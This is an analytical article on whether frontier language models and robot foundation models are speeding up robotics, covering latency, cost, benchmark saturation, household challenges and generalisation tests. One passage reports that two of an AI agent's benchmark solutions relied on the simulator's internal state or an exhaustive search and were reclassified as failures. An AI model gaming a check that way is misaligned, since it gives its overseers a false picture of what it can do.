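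The combination did best on the two harder sets of tasks. On RoboDojo, π0.5 supplied 86% of the executed steps, and Astra mostly stepped in to correct a target or prepare a grip. Michael expected this arrangement to come first. The results also seem better than those from July, when every model that Berman and colleagues used to direct MolmoAct did worse on the standard LIBERO tasks than MolmoAct alone, though the VLAs and tasks differ. The RoboDojo comparison may make Astra look better than it is, because Galbot took six of the ten tasks from the group where π0.5 does worst.

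The choice of tasks matters just as much for overall rankings. Astra briefly led the full RoboDojo benchmark, but Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* says that it struggled with precise tasks and excelled at tasks needing "book smarts", such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number. With a couple more precise tasks, another model could have ranked first. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) likewise warns that five earlier technical reports on Astra give only a partial picture, because each focuses on particular benchmarks or settings.

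### The wait between commands

In Galbot's walking tests, the simulator paused while Astra computed each command. Thirty seconds of movement took 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about 2 hours and 46 minutes. To keep up with a real robot, each call would have to finish in 0.12 seconds, about 330 times faster. Even with unlimited time to compute, Astra did not reach the goal in any of its five attempts.

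Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second. The models they tested produced 0.2 to 0.4 a second without extended reasoning. No model got the simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor, even when the simulator was paused between commands.

An arm fixed to a bench doesn't fall over while it waits, so slow control could still be useful in a laboratory or for light manufacturing. But the computation also costs money. Galbot's RoboDojo tests used about 23 million tokens per attempt when Astra worked alone, and about 12 million when π0.5 proposed the movements. Even with a VLA doing most of the moving, token use fell by only about half, because Astra still had to review its proposals.

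Better control software can remove some of the delay without a faster model. According to Laurente-Ticong, Robocurve had Astra use real robot arms to stand three bottles upright, then gave it tools for adjusting the arms' speed and sending several commands at once. With the tools, successes rose from 5 out of 10 attempts to all 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The average cost of running the model per attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72.

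Improvements like this make it hard to tell how much of a new result comes from the model itself. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) finds that well-designed control software, examples and enough time can bring many isolated benchmarks close to saturation. The remaining problems include recovering from failures, transferring skills between tasks, and limits on time, cost and safety in real-world use.

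### A frontier model inside a robot policy

Another way to avoid long waits is to use a large model's knowledge without having it reason in words. For *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built VLAs on backbones with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters, the largest being DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. They froze each backbone and trained a new action expert on top, with the same design and robot demonstrations each time. To save time, the largest version runs only the first half of DeepSeek's language layers, once per action chunk, and activates only some of its parameters for each token.

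The large backbone was particularly useful when demonstrations were scarce. On one set of LIBERO tasks, it succeeded 87.8% of the time after ten demonstrations per task, while a 2-billion-parameter backbone succeeded 85.6% of the time after fifty. On LIBERO-PRO, it succeeded 45.1% of the time, compared with at most 31.3% for the smaller backbones.

Yu and colleagues also ran a test on a real robot, which had to pick up a phone charger with one hand, pass it to the other and plug it in. The test included the backbone of π0.5, which is small but had already been trained on a large amount of robot data.

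| Backbone | Successes, familiar positions | Successes, new positions | Median time per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 (2 billion parameters) | 4 of 10 | 5 of 15 | 311 ms |
| π0.5 (small, trained on robot data) | 8 of 10 | 7 of 15 | 262 ms |
| DeepSeek (552 billion parameters) | 9 of 10 | 8 of 15 | 384 ms |

The improvement from 4 successes to 9 is large, but ten trials is a small sample. By Fisher's exact test, two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about 6% of the time. A policy that succeeds in 9 out of 10 trials could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. DeepSeek and π0.5 differ by a single trial in each setting, which is no evidence that either is more reliable.

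The π0.5 result matters for Michael's argument because, if a small backbone with robot training does about as well as one with 552 billion parameters, frontier knowledge and robot data may each reduce the need for the other. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of size. On simulated kitchen tasks, backbones from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters performed about the same, and only DeepSeek did clearly better. But DeepSeek also has a different design from the others and received more than twice as many tokens per observation.

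Speed is less of a problem here than with Astra. DeepSeek's version had a median delay of 216 milliseconds per chunk in the simulated kitchen, compared with 115 for a 2-billion-parameter backbone. On the real robot its median delay was 384 milliseconds, but it still completed the task fastest because it spent less time fumbling with the plug. It needs four data-centre chips, while the smaller backbones each ran on one. According to Understanding Robots, the largest version of RT-2 in 2023, with 55 billion parameters, also needed four chips and could output only one to three commands a second. Developers then moved to smaller models largely for speed, but ScaleVLA suggests that may not be necessary.

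### Training robots instead of controlling them

There is much less evidence for Michael's other suggestion, that frontier models will transform how engineers train robot models. Berman and colleagues gave language models four hours, a graphics chip and control over the reward and the simulation, and asked them to train policies for walking and balancing. Claude models improved at this from one generation to the next. On simpler control problems, though, nearly all the models did worse when they trained a policy than when they wrote a controller in code.

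Tsui and colleagues propose training VLAs on their agent's successful scripts, since the scripts need no human demonstrator. They haven't shown that a policy trained on these scripts works on a real robot. The scripts also need checking, because two solutions first counted as successes on one benchmark relied on the simulator's internal state or an exhaustive search of final positions. The researchers reclassified both as failures.

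*Understanding Robots* predicts that roboticists will use Astra to generate simulated environments and training data, and says this might speed up progress significantly. None of these experiments tested whether language models can make simulations of friction and soft materials more accurate.

### Does ability double every two months?

The Economist's November leader, as summarised by the Romanian news site Digi24, says the ability of language models connected to robots doubles every two months "according to some statistics". The summary omits who measured this, on which tasks and over what period. A search didn't find the original measurement, so the figure deserves little weight.

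The nearest published measurement is Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Playground, a company that offers robot-model evaluations, rates policies by how often one outscores another on the same benchmark. If the difference in rating is $\Delta$, the odds that the higher-rated policy outscores the other are

$$\text{odds} = 10^{\Delta/400}$$

so the odds double with every 120 points. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is about 800 points above π0's, which corresponds to odds of about 100 to 1. By this measure, the best policy's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months over two years, and about every five weeks since September 2026.

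Neither figure is two months, and Playground's index covers specialised robot models as well as language models. The five-week figure also depends heavily on two releases, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which together added 281 points in eight days and so multiplied the odds by five. Doubling the odds also doesn't double what a robot can do. If the odds of outscoring π0 rise from 50:1 to 100:1, the chance of doing so rises only from about 98% to 99%.

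Playground's data is more useful for finding out why language models have improved. Michael's argument depends on general ability carrying over to robots, and among the 21 language models Playground tested, those that were better at coding were usually better at controlling robots too (rank correlation 0.81). But GPT-6.2 Astra's rating was 382 points higher than expected from its coding scores, and Claude Fable 5.2's was 190 points higher. By contrast, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was much better at coding than Gemini 4 Argon, but its rating was only 70 points higher than Argon's.

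Playground believes that AI laboratories have started to fine-tune their models specifically for robots, although it acknowledges that public results can't establish the cause of the latest jump. If Playground is right, the jump came partly from ordinary robotics work by companies with unusually large resources. In that case, progress could still be fast, but it might run into the same shortage of robot data that limits everyone else. The laboratories do seem interested in robots. Robocurve's founders claim in Y Combinator's *Robocurve* that frontier laboratories are aiming for general-purpose robotics by 2028.

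### How roboticists have reacted

Astra surprised roboticists, but they disagree about what it means for their own models. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Understanding Robots that Astra's abilities had "kind of shocked people", but that it is currently "not very useful". Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks a single large model could eventually handle both the reasoning and the movements. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will take over robotics, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too big to run on a robot. A robot would still need a small model of its own in case the internet connection failed.

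Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian robotics laboratory Pantograph, is far more optimistic. He argues in Hindustan Times that once robots can reliably perform a series of dexterous actions, existing AI will be able to chain them into complex tasks. He expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. His argument assumes reliable dexterity, the part that Astra finds hardest and Brooks expects to take much longer.

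In *Robot-Use Agents*, Phillip Isola of MIT accepts that language models still control robots much worse than dedicated systems do, but thinks they could spread robot intelligence much faster. Companies now customise a model for each type of robot, which takes a lot of engineering. A language model in the cloud could instead control any connected machine whose software gives it access to the sensors and motors, so an old factory arm might gain new abilities through a software update. Isola notes that the same connection would be vulnerable to hackers.

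Companies that train robot models from scratch have reason to hope that he is wrong. Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive, told Understanding Robots that he had worried for years that robots' ability to generalise came almost entirely from language models. He felt reassured in August, when the company's GEN-1.5 was asked to put a block in a bowl covered with paper and removed the paper without being told to. The next day, Robocurve found that Anthropic's general-purpose Opus 5 could also do this, but it took seven minutes instead of seven seconds.

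## Is there a measurement that shows faster progress?

GEN-1's 99% success rates and Astra's sudden skill with a robot arm look like signs that robots are improving faster than before. To show that progress has sped up, researchers need to give robots the same test on at least three dates and choose the scale before seeing the results. None of the well-known measurements clearly meets these conditions, though one index comes close.

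### Why the scale has to come first

Suppose researchers give the best available robot model the same household test every January. The success rate is 40% in the first year, 60% in the second and 75% in the third. Whether progress has sped up depends on how the researchers compare those numbers.

| Scale | First to second year | Second to third year | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | up 20 points | up 15 points | Slower |
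| Odds of success | 0.67 to 1.5 (×2.25) | 1.5 to 3 (×2) | Slightly slower |
| Share of failures removed | 60% to 40% (33% removed) | 40% to 25% (37.5% removed) | Faster |

For a success rate $p$, the odds are $p/(1-p)$, the number of successes for each failure. The share of failures removed is

$$1 - \frac{1-p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}$$

All of these scales are valid. A customer who counts finished jobs gets 200 more per thousand attempts after the first improvement and another 150 after the second. But if a person has to deal with every failure, one attendant can look after 50% more robots after the first improvement and a further 60% more after the second. Researchers who choose the scale after seeing the results can therefore report either a slowdown or an acceleration from the same data.

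The test also has to be large. In percentage points, the slowdown in this example is only five points. If the researchers make $n$ independent attempts on each date, the standard error of that figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + 4p_2(1-p_2) + p_3(1-p_3)}{n}}$$

The middle score counts twice because it belongs to both intervals. With 100 attempts a year, the standard error of the estimated slowdown is about 12 points, more than twice the slowdown itself. Reducing the error to 2.5 points would take about 2,200 attempts a year, whereas ScaleVLA's phone-charger test had 25 per model. Generalist's comparison of GEN-0 with GEN-1 covers only two dates, which is too few to show whether progress sped up.

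### Holson's household challenges

Benjie Holson set his 15 challenges in September 2025, aiming for tasks beyond the robots of the day. According to *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, robots that learned from demonstrations generally lacked force feedback at the wrist, control of individual fingers, a sense of touch, and precision better than 1 to 3 centimetres. Holson chose five kinds of task that he thought would need more than those robots could do (doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet jobs), with a bronze, silver and gold medal for each. To win a medal, a general-purpose robot had to do the task on its own in an uncut video, taking no more than ten times as long as Holson.

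He expected someone to claim the easiest door task by December, and IHMC Robotics did so in October with a time of 18 seconds. Physical Intelligence claimed ten tasks shortly before Christmas. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* counts 11, probably because it includes peeling an orange with a metal tool, which the company doesn't count.

A month later, Holson wrote in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* that robots had completed nearly all his challenges 15 months sooner than he expected, which he took as a sign that robotics was moving very fast. But a forecast can also be wrong because the forecaster misjudged what robots could already do. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers, and that he had thought the key and peanut butter tasks would require force sensing. Robots might have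 been able to do some of the tasks months before he set them, if anyone had tried.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives more detailed results than the medal count. The company fine-tuned a model based on π0.6, using under nine hours of data for most tasks. The robots finished about half their attempts and got through 72% of each task on average. The company also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model with no earlier robot training, which never completed a task and made only 9% progress. This is good evidence that broad robot training helps, but it compares two kinds of model at one date. If the company had also fine-tuned π0 and π0.5 on the same data, it could have compared three generations.

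The medals are a crude measure because they require only one success. A robot that succeeds one time in ten can win a medal if its owners film about ten attempts. The date of a medal therefore marks when a task became possible, which may be long before a robot can do it reliably.

Holson's second list, from January 2026, includes separating an egg yolk, throwing a yo-yo, sorting a poker hand and getting into a car. It still appears to have no winners. Holson made these tasks harder because robots had done earlier ones, and few companies may have tried them, so the lack of winners is not good evidence of a slowdown after the rush of late 2025. Some of the original challenges also remain open, such as hanging up a dress shirt, which Holson had predicted would take three to ten years.

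### The 100 metres

The robot games in Beijing do repeat the same events. The best 100-metre time in 2025 was 21.50 seconds, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot breaks human 100m record with 9.39 dash* (2026). Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) reports that a robot ran the distance in 9.39 seconds on the opening day in August 2026, and that the time fell to 8.86 in qualifying and 8.64 in the final. The best standing high jump rose from 0.95 to 2.88 metres. The winning time over 1,500 metres fell from 6 minutes 34.40 seconds to 2 minutes 21.64 seconds, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026).

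Another games in 2027 would provide a third result, but whether progress had sped up would again depend on the scale. The 100-metre time fell by 12.86 seconds in a year, to 8.64 seconds, so it can't fall by that much again. Average speed rose from 4.7 to 11.6 metres per second. For a larger gain in speed over the next year, a robot would have to finish in less than 5.4 seconds. For a larger percentage gain, it would have to finish in less than 3.5 seconds.

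The conditions also changed between the two games. People controlled most of the robots remotely in 2025, according to Open's *The Robot Olympics* (2026), while more than 40% of events in 2026 required autonomy. The number of teams rose 138% to 666, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). A bigger field tends to produce a faster winner even if the typical team hasn't improved.

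Much of the gain came from building robots for one event. Scott Walter, who researches robot companies for an investment fund, told Live Science that the makers of the sprinting robots had removed hands, wrists and many of the joints in the arms, hips and ankles. This made the robots lighter and their legs easier to swing. They could accelerate in a straight line but couldn't run a bend or stop without crashing. OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) shows officials putting out a fire on a robot that had hit the barrier after the final.

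Some of the other events would track progress over time better if the organisers kept the rules the same. In one, robots had 30 minutes to plug in three vehicles, charge them and return the connectors. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, argues that contests on everyday tasks can show what happens when things go wrong. Jonathan Hurst told OPB that the real test of progress is whether humanoids can work autonomously for hours in warehouses and factories.

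### Epoch AI's task ratings

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has assessed robots on tasks like these. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed how well the best robot of any shape could do each of 14 tasks without human control. They chose the tasks based on their economic importance, how widely the underlying skills would apply, and whether enough evidence existed. They then reviewed company demonstrations, papers and deployments for reliability, speed, cost and the ability to cope with new places and objects, and put each task in one of five categories.

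| Category | Standard | Tasks in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish |
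| Validated in the lab | Robots have most of the abilities, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or scope | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially, with proven value | Picking and placing varied items, navigating underwater |

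This is a careful assessment of how good robots were in early 2026, but it covers only one date. The 88% failure rate that *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites from Stanford's AI Index also covers only one date, so it is compatible with slow, fast or accelerating progress.

Results from later in 2026 would probably change few of Epoch's ratings. Dyna-2 turned a key in a lockbox 90% of the time, but Epoch's task requires keys that weren't in the training data. Xiaomi's robots tidied sofas and put away shoes in unfamiliar homes, which supports the rating for tidying but wasn't a pilot with customers. Understanding AI reports that a couple of companies plan to put robots in homes by the end of the year. That could move tidying or laundry up a category, but only if the robots work by themselves. Understanding AI expects some of them to depend heavily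 on remote operators.

The rating for packages may have been too low from the start. Rivière and Denain say they knew of no real-world deployment, and their main evidence is an hour-long video from Figure. But Ambi's robot arms have sorted more than 100 million parcels for customers. That counts as a deployment only if the arms do enough of Epoch's task, which includes turning packages over and spreading out soft ones so that a scanner can read the barcodes.

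Small differences in the standard can change the result for other tasks too. Rivière and Denain credit Physical Intelligence with making beds "to a reasonable standard", but by September no one had won Holson's version, which has two sheets, a comforter and decorative pillows.

Epoch could repeat the exercise every year, or apply the same standards to the evidence from 2022 and 2024. Even if it had results for several dates, acceleration would be hard to measure because the categories are ranked without a fixed distance between them. Moving from early research to the lab may be a bigger or smaller advance than moving from the lab to a pilot. Counting the tasks that robots do outside the laboratory, currently 4 of 14, would avoid this problem, but that count also depends on prices, regulation and demand.

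A continuous scale might be the length of task that a robot completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Researchers already track software agents this way, and some of the human times exist because Holson has timed himself on 30 tasks. The duvet cover task took him a little under five minutes. But length is a poor guide to how hard a physical task is. Catching an egg takes about a second, and no robot has claimed the medal for it. Rivière and Denain report that Dyna's first model folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a success rate of 99.4%. Depending on how a task is defined, that is either one day-long task or 850 tasks that would each take a person about a minute.

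### High scores on familiar scenes

Simulated benchmarks seem to avoid these problems, because researchers can run thousands of identical attempts on any date. LIBERO, which VLA developers report most often, has been in use long enough to provide a series. Figures in Kadam and Parsa show success rising from 76.5% for OpenVLA to 97.1% for a version with better fine-tuning, and then to 98.6% for a later model called SimVLA. Progress slowed on all three scales from the invented example. For instance, the first improvement removed 88% of failures, and the second removed 52% of those that remained.

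But the slowdown is weak evidence about robots, because scores this close to 100% have almost no room to rise. SimVLA also reached its score without any robot pretraining before it learned the benchmark's tasks, so researchers can no longer use LIBERO to test whether such pretraining helps.

High scores may not even mean that a model understands the tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO tests models on the tasks they trained on, with the objects moved by barely visible amounts. They changed the scenes more noticeably to see what three VLAs had learned. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the simulated robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot closed its gripper where the bottle had been. Replacing the instruction with a random string of letters made almost no difference to its movements.

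The full benchmark varies the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task and the surroundings, with 50 attempts at each task. Moving the objects cut the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 from above 90% to zero. π0.5 did better, succeeding 38% of the time on one set of tasks. A rising LIBERO score, or one that suddenly accelerates, could therefore reflect better memorisation.

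LIBERO-PRO leaves more room for improvement. In the tests that accompanied CaP-Agent0, π0, from October 2024, averaged 0%, and π0.5, from April 2025, averaged 13%. ScaleVLA reached 45% in late 2026. Scores rose by roughly 26 points a year between the first two models and 21 points a year after that. The second gain was larger, at 32 points compared with 13, but it took about three times as long. The comparison is shaky because different teams ran the tests and may not have used the same tasks.

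Other benchmarks also show that small changes can make a policy fail. Kadam and Parsa report that in LIBERO-Plus, moving the camera or the robot's starting pose cut success from about 95% to less than 30%. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) compares each policy's score on the altered tasks with its score on the unaltered ones, using the same software for both. This isolates the effect of the change, though a policy with a low original score cannot drop as far.

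Tests on real robots avoid the simulator's simplifications, but the company that built the model usually chooses the tasks. It may pick tasks on which its newest model does best, which would exaggerate the latest gain. Holson's challenges were a partial exception because an outsider wrote the list, though Physical Intelligence decided which tasks to attempt and used stationary arms for some.

### Giving old and new models the same test

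One remedy is to rerun older models whenever a new test appears. This is laborious because each model has its own software, camera names and gripper units. If an engineer accidentally swaps the red and blue channels of an image, the model may perform badly without anyone knowing why. *XPolicyLab* (2026) provides a common format, which reduces the custom software needed to connect $N$ policies to $M$ tests from $N \times M$ pieces to $N + M$. For the project's 42 policies and three test settings, that is 45 pieces instead of 126.

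In the project's own trial, the format cut the time needed to connect one policy from over five hours to two, and a coding agent with prepared instructions cut it to 30 minutes. At that speed, a laboratory could test several generations of models on the same day, under the same conditions.

The results so far also show how much a ranking can depend on the test. On RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks, a policy called FastWAM had the highest success rate in clean scenes in August 2026, at 77.8%. When the simulator varied conditions such as lighting, clutter and table height, FastWAM succeeded only 1.9% of the time. π0.5 scored 70.7% in clean scenes and 46.0% in varied ones, the best result in varied scenes among the ten policies listed. FastWAM would have looked like progress on a chart of record scores in clean scenes, even though it was 44 points behind π0.5 in varied ones.

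RoboDojo leaves much more room for improvement. In early August, the best policy on its simulated tasks succeeded 14.88% of the time, compared with 6.91% for π0.5. The benchmark could track improvements for several years, unless developers start tuning their models for it. It is too new to have a long record, but running older models on it could supply one.

RoboArena compares policies on real robots. According to Kadam and Parsa, seven institutions use the same type of robot arm, and evaluators run two policies without knowing which is which, then judge which did better. More than 600 such comparisons ranked the policies more accurately than tests at a single central site. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* says this approach is appealing because each test on a real robot is expensive and a tournament needs fewer of them, and because developers find it harder to tune a model for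 tasks from many contributors.

But the approach depends on the evaluators' honesty. Some teams that volunteered for RoboArena often didn't finish the comparisons assigned to them, a problem that *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* discusses under the heading of benchmark hacking. If a team can guess which policy is its own, it could raise that policy's rating by abandoning comparisons that are going badly. AutoEval, another project in Kadam and Parsa's survey, removes some of the human labour and judgment by having robots detect success and reset the scene themselves, so they can repeat the same test day and night.

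Tournament ratings are well suited to measuring the pace of progress because they have no ceiling and can compare models that never competed directly, as long as both faced some of the same opponents. Playground's index uses such a rating and is the closest thing to evidence of acceleration. Its source is known, unlike that of the two-month doubling claim. The index's doubling time has been about five weeks since September 2026, much shorter than its two-year average of five months.

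But starting in September favors a finding of faster growth. Ratings rise in steps when companies release models, and a period that began just after the releases of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would show much slower growth or none. Choosing the dates after seeing the jump creates the same problem as choosing the scale afterwards. A fairer test would fix the period now, for example by comparing the gain over all of 2027 with the gains in 2025 and 2026.

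## Do robots cope with places, objects and tasks they were not trained on?

In one simulated test, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 succeeded in none of 20 attempts at a task without fine-tuning and in all 20 with it. Broad training alone wasn't enough in this test, but the model became reliable after fine-tuning on data for that particular task.

Much of the disagreement about the pace comes down to how often this will be necessary. The work needed to get robots doing $n$ different jobs is roughly

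$$W = W_0 + nc$$

where $W_0$ is the work of building a shared model and $c$ is the extra data and engineering for each job. A demonstration involves only one job or a few, so a better shared model can make demonstrations far more impressive even if $c$ hardly changes. Widespread use involves thousands of jobs, so it depends mainly on $c$. If that stays high, better models will speed up demonstrations more than use.

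Robots generalise when they succeed with something that wasn't in their training data, which lowers the cost of each job. Suppose a robot has learned to fold hand towels in a laboratory. Folding the same towels in a stranger's bedroom means generalising to a new place. Folding a bath sheet involves a new object, and making a bed is a new task. Moving the policy to a robot with longer arms means generalising to a new body. Companies use "zero-shot" for all four, so the term means little unless they specify what was new. Epoch AI's review in early 2026 found that companies rarely showed any such generalisation.

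### New places

Homes are a demanding test because their layouts, furniture and lighting differ. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls generalisation a bigger challenge for robotics than agility or dexterity. The company tested the π0.5 model in three homes that weren't in its training data, and the robot managed some long chores, such as cleaning a kitchen.

A year later it took π0.7 to four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms. Ai and colleagues set 14 jobs, each a sequence of three to six instructions to tidy things away, open furniture or wipe up spills. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than π0.5 or π0.6. This measure gives higher scores than counting finished jobs would. A robot that follows 90% of its instructions would complete a six-step job only about 53% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

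Figure used a stricter measure for its model Helix 2.5. On September 17, 2026, Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, announced that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent its legged humanoid into them without any new training. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the rules:

| Chore | Standard for success | Time limit |
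|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | One minute per toy |
| Folding towels | Each towel's four corners within an inch of one another | Three minutes per towel |
| Making a bed | Pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, with the duvet smooth | One minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

Figure set these rules in advance and gave no credit for partly finished chores. If a person stepped in for safety, the attempt counted as a failure. For each chore, the company used the same version of the model in all 30 homes.

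Figure's robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Kommersant's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. A version trained without Index, Figure's collection of videos that people record of their everyday activities with phones and wearable cameras, succeeded about 9% of the time. Both versions had the same design and the same data for each chore, and Figure compared them in blind evaluations, so the improvement almost certainly came from Index. But Figure ran the trials itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results haven't been through independent peer review.

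The 9% figure is also a weak baseline, because that version started from random parameters and learned only from the data for each chore. Helix 02, the previous model, is a more useful comparison because it started from a vision-language model and trained on data from the place where Figure tested it. Infobae reports that on one task, Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much task data, none of it from the test homes. If this holds for other chores, it would considerably reduce the cost of moving a robot into a new home.

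The homes were new to the robot, but Figure had fine-tuned Helix 2.5 on each of the chores with data from elsewhere, and Index contains recordings of them too. The company says no chore in the test makes up more than 1.9% of Index, so the result doesn't depend on one chore dominating the data. But 1.9% could still be a lot of video. Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day, and 1.9% of a single day's video would be about 960 hours.

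People also helped in small ways that don't count as safety interventions. In one of Figure's videos, a person hands the robot the basket, according to 凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). In another video, the robot takes more than five minutes to fold four towels. Figure cautions that general humanoid robotics isn't solved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

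### New objects

Figure used new objects as well as new homes. Staff set aside the test toys, towels and bedding, then used an AI model and human reviewers to check that none of them appeared in the data for each chore. The trials therefore show that the robot can cope with both kinds of change at once, but not which kind caused more failures.

A new object is harder for a robot to handle when familiar movements don't work on it. An unfamiliar towel may be larger or stiffer than those in the training data, but the robot can fold it in much the same way. Pete Florence of Generalist gives the example of a bag with buckles instead of a zip. The robot still has to open the bag, but the movement that opens a zip won't undo a buckle.

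Generalist's latest model can sometimes change its method when it has a different tool. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes how the company fine-tuned the model on five minutes of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When the robot had a banana instead, it swept with the banana. When it had a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl. The company searched descriptions of nearly 1.9 million scenes in its pretraining data and found nothing closely similar. A robot needs this kind of flexibility to handle a bag with buckles, but the company gives no success rate for these improvisations, so they may be rare.

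Robots in commercial use have had more modest abilities. Galbot says its pharmacy robot needs five minutes of training per product. At that rate, training it on 5,000 products would take about 417 hours, or ten working weeks, though Galbot could presumably reuse the training at other sites that sell the same products. This approach also suits a pharmacy better than a home, because a pharmacy has a complete list of its stock and knows when something new will arrive, while a homeowner has no such list and is unlikely to want to train a robot whenever someone buys a new mug.

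### New tasks

To do a new task, a robot first has to follow the instruction instead of repeating what it usually does in a similar scene. Many policies fail at this. In the LIBERO-PRO tests, replacing the instruction with random letters made almost no difference. Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 could follow instructions that reversed familiar jobs. It had learned to put rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub, and they told it to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. It did much better than the company's earlier models. They also told it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, though the recordings only showed food being moved from the fridge to the microwave. The generated pictures of the goal were critical for this task.

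π0.7 could also do some short tasks for which the company had collected no robot data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping headphones. Removing the fifth of the robot data with the most varied tasks made the model substantially worse at new short tasks. It did significantly better when the researchers removed a random fifth instead, so variety seems to matter here more than volume.

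Longer tasks at first needed a person's help. Ai and colleagues say that just asking the robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer wouldn't work. Instead, someone coached it with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The robot earned points for opening the fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the fryer, but it didn't have to set the temperature or start the cooking. After the researchers trained the high-level model on the coaching, the robot did about as well without a coach. The task wasn't entirely new, since similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets.

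In the company's tests, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, and 60% to 80% of the time on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues scored the tests themselves, and they say that with so much data they can't be certain which tasks are truly new.

GEN-1.5 can learn a task from a single demonstration without any coaching. The model takes in the last 30 seconds of video, along with other sensor readings and the robot's movements. A person performs the task once with a pair of hand-held grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds, and the company inserts the recording into this 30-second input. The model then controls the robot as if the demonstration had just happened. This is in-context learning, which language models also do when they continue a pattern from an example in the prompt.

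In Generalist's own tests on ten short tasks, including opening jars and taking money out of wallets, its model GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time on average after one demonstration. Brief training on five minutes of recordings per task, or about 50 demonstrations, raised the average to 83%. Humanoid Guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* notes that the announcement included no independent validation. Another startup, Skild AI, claims that its model S1 can also learn a task from one demonstration.

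The text of Generalist's post doesn't give a success rate for the same model without a demonstration, so it is hard to tell how much the robot learns from one. In one of the company's examples, the robot puts a marker into a cup, which a model trained on many recordings of people tidying desks might do without a demonstration. The learning is also temporary. eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* notes that a single demonstration doesn't change the model's parameters, so the robot needs the recording again the next time it does the task.

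The amount of data needed per task has fallen very quickly. Physical Intelligence's sock task took about eight hours of recordings in late 2025, GEN-1 took about an hour per task in April 2026, and GEN-1.5 took five minutes in August. But the tasks also became shorter and simpler, and the success rate fell from 99% with GEN-1 to 83% with GEN-1.5. Generalist describes one-shot learning as a quick way to reach a basic level that further training can improve. The cost of that further training matters more to a customer, and these tests don't measure it.

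Owners of NEO, a humanoid home robot from the company 1X, will be able to book a remote expert to supervise chores that are new to the robot or too complicated for it, according to Market Business News.

### New robot bodies

Robots differ in arm length, arm weight, number of joints and camera position, so a movement that works on one may fail on another. If each new model needed its own recordings, companies would have to collect data again whenever they changed their hardware.

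Ai and colleagues tested this by having π0.7 fold T-shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are much longer and heavier than the arms in most of the company's folding data. The company had recorded the UR5e arms doing other jobs but never folding laundry, so only the combination of robot and task was new. The robot folded the shirt successfully 80% of the time. On the smaller robot, operators usually tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms better.

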